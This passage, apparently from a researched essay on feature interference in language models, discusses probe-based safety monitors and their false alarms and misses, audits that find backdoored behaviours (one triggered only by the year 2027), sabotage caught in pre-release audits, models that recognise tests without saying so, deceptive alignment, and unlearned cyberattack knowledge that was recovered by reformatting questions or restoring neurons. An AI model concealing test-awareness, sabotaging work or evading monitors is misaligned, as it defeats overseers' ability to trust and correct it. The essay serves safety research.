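- a monitor reports a feature that is absent, because other features raised its reading;
- a monitor or auditor overlooks a feature that is present;
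- a model passes a test of each ability but misbehaves on a combination that nobody tried;
- a test suggests that an ability has gone when it has only become harder to reach.

There is strong evidence that abilities can survive attempts to remove them, but accidental interference is probably not the main reason. The theory of interference is more directly relevant to false alarms and untested combinations, for which there is less evidence from large language models.

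### Why developers are turning to activations

Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this works less well if the model can solve problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, cites two recent signs in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this kind of monitoring is getting harder. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document about the model's tests and risks, that the model was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that monitors that inspect activations directly have therefore become more urgent.

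Feature overlap can distort a probe's reading of a model's activations, but it cannot alter the model's written reasoning once the model has produced it. Interference will therefore matter more to monitoring if developers come to rely on probes.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed monitoring systems that start with a probe, according to the newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026). The probe checks the traffic using little compute and passes suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more.

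### False alarms

A probe in such a system can give many false alarms and still be useful. Suppose that 100 out of a million messages are harmful, and that the probe catches 95 of them and flags 1% of the rest. It passes about 10,100 messages to the classifier, nearly all of them harmless. If the classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones, the system raises about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones. The five harmful messages that the probe missed never reach the classifier.

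In this arrangement, false alarms from overlap mostly waste computing time, while misses let harmful messages through. The calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the probe's, which is more plausible if the classifier reads the text than if it reads the same activations as the probe.

Shone and Dunlap tested monitors that need no training, built from neurons in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of those passages, and the words their output vectors promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

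Interference could explain why the trained classifiers did better, since a classifier can learn to cancel overlaps, while a neuron's input weights are already fixed. But the classifiers would also do better if each neuron responded to only some kinds of harmful text, or if a neuron had a second, legitimate function, like the one that promotes "John". The comparison therefore does not show how many errors came from overlap. The clearest demonstrations that overlap alone can cause a false alarm still come from theory and small networks.

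### Missed features

Missed features are well documented in language models, but overlap between features is not always the cause. For example, the dictionary unit that responded to other words beginning with "S" missed "short" because of how the dictionary learned.

Someone who reads neurons one at a time can also miss a feature that is spread over many of them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared explanations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, based on single neurons with explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations reflected the network's function less completely and were harder for people to understand. However, AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata attributes much of the difficulty with InceptionV1's neurons to its outdated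 design. The result may therefore be weak evidence about current language models.

Anthropic has used another method that describes whole activation vectors in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

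The independent checks matter because training rewards a description for rebuilding the vector, even if the description is false. When features overlap, different combinations can produce almost the same vector. In the pentagon, for example, two features active together produce the same vector as a weaker activation of the feature between them. A description could therefore rebuild the vector well while naming a feature that is absent and omitting two that are present.

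### Hidden behaviours and untested combinations

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons can help an auditor find behaviours added to a model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the test used 68 adapters, small sets of weights that modify an existing model. Ten were clean controls, and 58 produced hidden behaviours, such as accepting an invented fact or assuming the user's gender. Some models gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and did not confirm it when someone guessed correctly.

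Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor, without being told what each model had learned. It audited every altered model three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

| Tools available to the auditor | Correct audits of altered models |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

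The neuron readings helped because fine-tuning seemed to reuse neurons that already had a function in the original model, so neuron descriptions made before fine-tuning could still be useful afterwards. This is good evidence that internal readings can reveal behaviour that output tests miss, although the best-equipped auditor still failed in a quarter of attempts.

The audits were easier than many real ones in some respects. The method compares each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. Small, deliberate changes may also be easier to find than behaviour that developed gradually throughout training. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of each model's training that no real auditor would have. Because the success rates cover only altered models, they do not show how often the auditor would wrongly report a problem in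 an unaltered one.

Automated auditors can also need human help. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes a test in which audits before release caught models that sabotaged their work openly, but only when people reviewed the transcripts by hand. Automated agents working alone missed subtler sabotage.

One of the 58 altered models would talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour appeared in no output, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. A tester relying on outputs could have tried hundreds of topics without finding it. Trying 1,000 topics with each of 50 years would take 50,000 prompts, and the trigger could just as easily have been a name or a place.

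This example shows how a set of tests can miss a behaviour that depends on an untested condition. It does not show that interference causes such behaviours, since someone deliberately trained this one into the model. New abilities can also come from combining separate pieces of knowledge, without interference. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that models may combine seemingly harmless information for harmful purposes. Removing all that information could seriously damage legitimate uses, and testing each piece separately would reveal nothing dangerous.

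Small networks provide direct evidence that interference causes failures on combinations of features, but the evidence in language models is less direct. Hewitt's optimised vectors show that such failures are possible, but not how often ordinary prompts cause them.

### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

The clearest failures of capability tests come from unlearning. Shone and Dunlap studied 23 public models whose developers had used unlearning to suppress knowledge about cyberattacks. The test, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Developers usually ask the model to choose A, B, C or D, and in that format some of the 23 models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

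The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Changing the form of the test therefore revealed knowledge that the usual score had missed. The other nine models did not do this, but they may still have had the knowledge.

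Neuron readings helped show how the methods hid the answers. Some methods worked like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Text about cybersecurity activated the trigger, which disrupted the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way.

Other methods seemed to let the answer form in the middle layers and then suppress it near the output. These included gradient ascent, which trains a model to make unwanted text less likely. The methods multiplied the activations of some neurons, which were already active on all text, by 3 to 50. One method, TAR, multiplied them by up to several hundred.

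Two interventions suggest that much of the knowledge remained. In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some suppressed answers ranked first again. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

The second result resembles interference deliberately introduced through training. If unlearning adds a large vector to the residual stream whenever the text concerns cybersecurity, it shifts the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with that vector. In most transformers, rescaling the stream would then also shrink the original signals relative to the new one. Subtracting the added vector would make those signals easier to read again. This explanation fits the result, but such interference differs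 from ordinary superposition, where features overlap because the model lacks room for them all.

Earlier work had reached a similar conclusion without examining neurons. In a study by Deeb and Roger, an attacker trained the model on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. The researchers then tested it on other such facts that nobody could guess from the first set. Its accuracy recovered to 88% of the level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网, which could not have happened if the model had lost those other facts.

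Forgotten information can sometimes be recovered without further training. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research. Standard tests suggested that models had forgotten certain information, but the researchers could still recover some of it by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that they recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of tests. That is the highest rate and may not be typical.

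Unlearning can also damage knowledge that developers want to keep. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measured its effects on the target topic, on other knowledge in the same field, and on distant fields. The effect generally weakened with distance but did not disappear. Features with overlapping directions could cause this, because changing one would affect the others, but shared neurons or general damage to the model could also explain it. An auditor who tested only neighbouring topics would therefore miss some of the harm.

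### Other reasons for surprising behaviour

Most of these failures have a plausible explanation other than accidental interference. The format of a question can hide knowledge that the model still has. Another explanation may be weak elicitation, in which a tester fails to draw out an ability because the prompts are poor or the model needs a little more training, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

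Random sampling is a simpler reason that audits can miss bad behaviour. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model behaves badly in one reply out of 1,000, a tester who collects 500 replies has a 61% chance of never seeing it. In a million replies to users, it would happen about 1,000 times.

Small rounding differences can change a model's reply even without random sampling. The *Neuron Persona Library* strengthened or reversed the output of each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" Although the model always chose the most probable next token, running the same prompt in a different batch altered the rounding enough to change about a third of the replies when the intervention was strong.

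The clearest effects were more stable. In 536 of 580 cases where the model had clearly claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, the result stayed the same across three batch arrangements. Strong steering probably makes a model more sensitive to rounding than ordinary use does. Still, a researcher who sees a strange reply under steering should repeat the run before attributing it to overlapping features.

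Unfamiliar inputs can also cause errors, because few similar inputs appeared in training. An explanation based on ordinary text may be of little use for these inputs. testingthewaters proposes that an explanation in such cases should predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, even without any overlap between features. This is a practical concern because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so, although such a belief need not change what a model does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals aims that conflict with its developers' wishes.

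Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would suggest this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Rephrase the request but keep its subjects | The failure depends on the phrasing |
| Sampling or rounding | Repeat the prompt, including in different batches | The result varies between runs |
| Weak elicitation | Train on related examples that do not give away the answers | The missing ability appears |
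| Unfamiliar input | Try equally unusual inputs that need only one ability | The model fails on them as often |
| Recognition of a test | Suppress the internal signal for being in a test | The model behaves differently |
| Interference | Subtract unrelated features' contributions from the affected reading | The failure disappears |

These comparisons would not always give a clear answer. For instance, suppressing a model's signal that it is being tested is a form of steering, so it could also change features that overlap with that signal. An unfamiliar combination of subjects could cause interference and also be hard for other reasons. The studies of unlearning and hidden behaviours were not designed to isolate interference, so they do not show how much unpredictability it causes.

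### Whether alignment researchers can ignore interference

Researchers who worry about a model's aims might reasonably ignore interference if it causes only occasional random errors. Olah and colleagues think this is quite likely right, or at least that interference weights matter much less for alignment than real weights. They note that whether interference weights matter may depend on a researcher's goals, because they might help to explain adversarial inputs.

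Accidental overlaps between features are arguably unlikely to produce sustained deception, because it takes several coordinated steps in the right order. The model has to recognise the situation, work out a false answer and remain consistent with it. On this argument, a researcher looking for such behaviour would do better to search for connections that would have improved the model's performance in training.

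Those connections are hard to identify. If the test text never mentions 2027, the loss-based test would not detect a connection that the model uses only when the year is 2027. An auditor who discarded every connection without a measurable effect could therefore discard a deliberate backdoor along with the noise.

Interference could also matter for alignment by making oversight less reliable, even if it never gives a model bad aims. A deceptive plan might come entirely from real weights, rather than those produced by interference, while overlap between features keeps a probe from detecting it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety. Olah and colleagues, who ask readers to treat their note as preliminary, suggest that whether anyone can analyse a whole model's mechanisms may depend on whether they can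 ignore interference weights.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want researchers to show how much influence the details they leave out could have. They propose adapting renormalisation, a set of methods from physics for describing a system at different levels of detail. For example, a physicist can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. The methods separate details whose influence grows at larger scales from those whose influence shrinks, so that a researcher can justify leaving out the ones that shrink.

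In a neural network, this would require a cut-off that matches the finest detail the network uses. A dictionary with too few units might merge features that the model treats differently, and one with too many might split a useful feature into meaningless pieces. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that neural networks meet the strict physical conditions for renormalisation. Their paper sets out a research programme, and if full guarantees prove unattainable, they would accept diagnostics that show when details can safely be ignored.

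Such guarantees are hard to obtain because interference can be much larger in the worst case than in a typical one. The 2,500 unrelated neurons in the earlier example typically shift a reading by about 1 in total, but if they all pushed the same way, they would shift it by 50. If the model's behaviour changed only when the reading shifted by at least 3, an auditor could usually ignore these neurons. But to guarantee that they were harmless, the auditor would have to rule out cases where many more of them push one way than the other.

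*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Such experiments can show how often a monitor fails on a representative sample of ordinary inputs, but they give much less assurance about inputs chosen to evade it.
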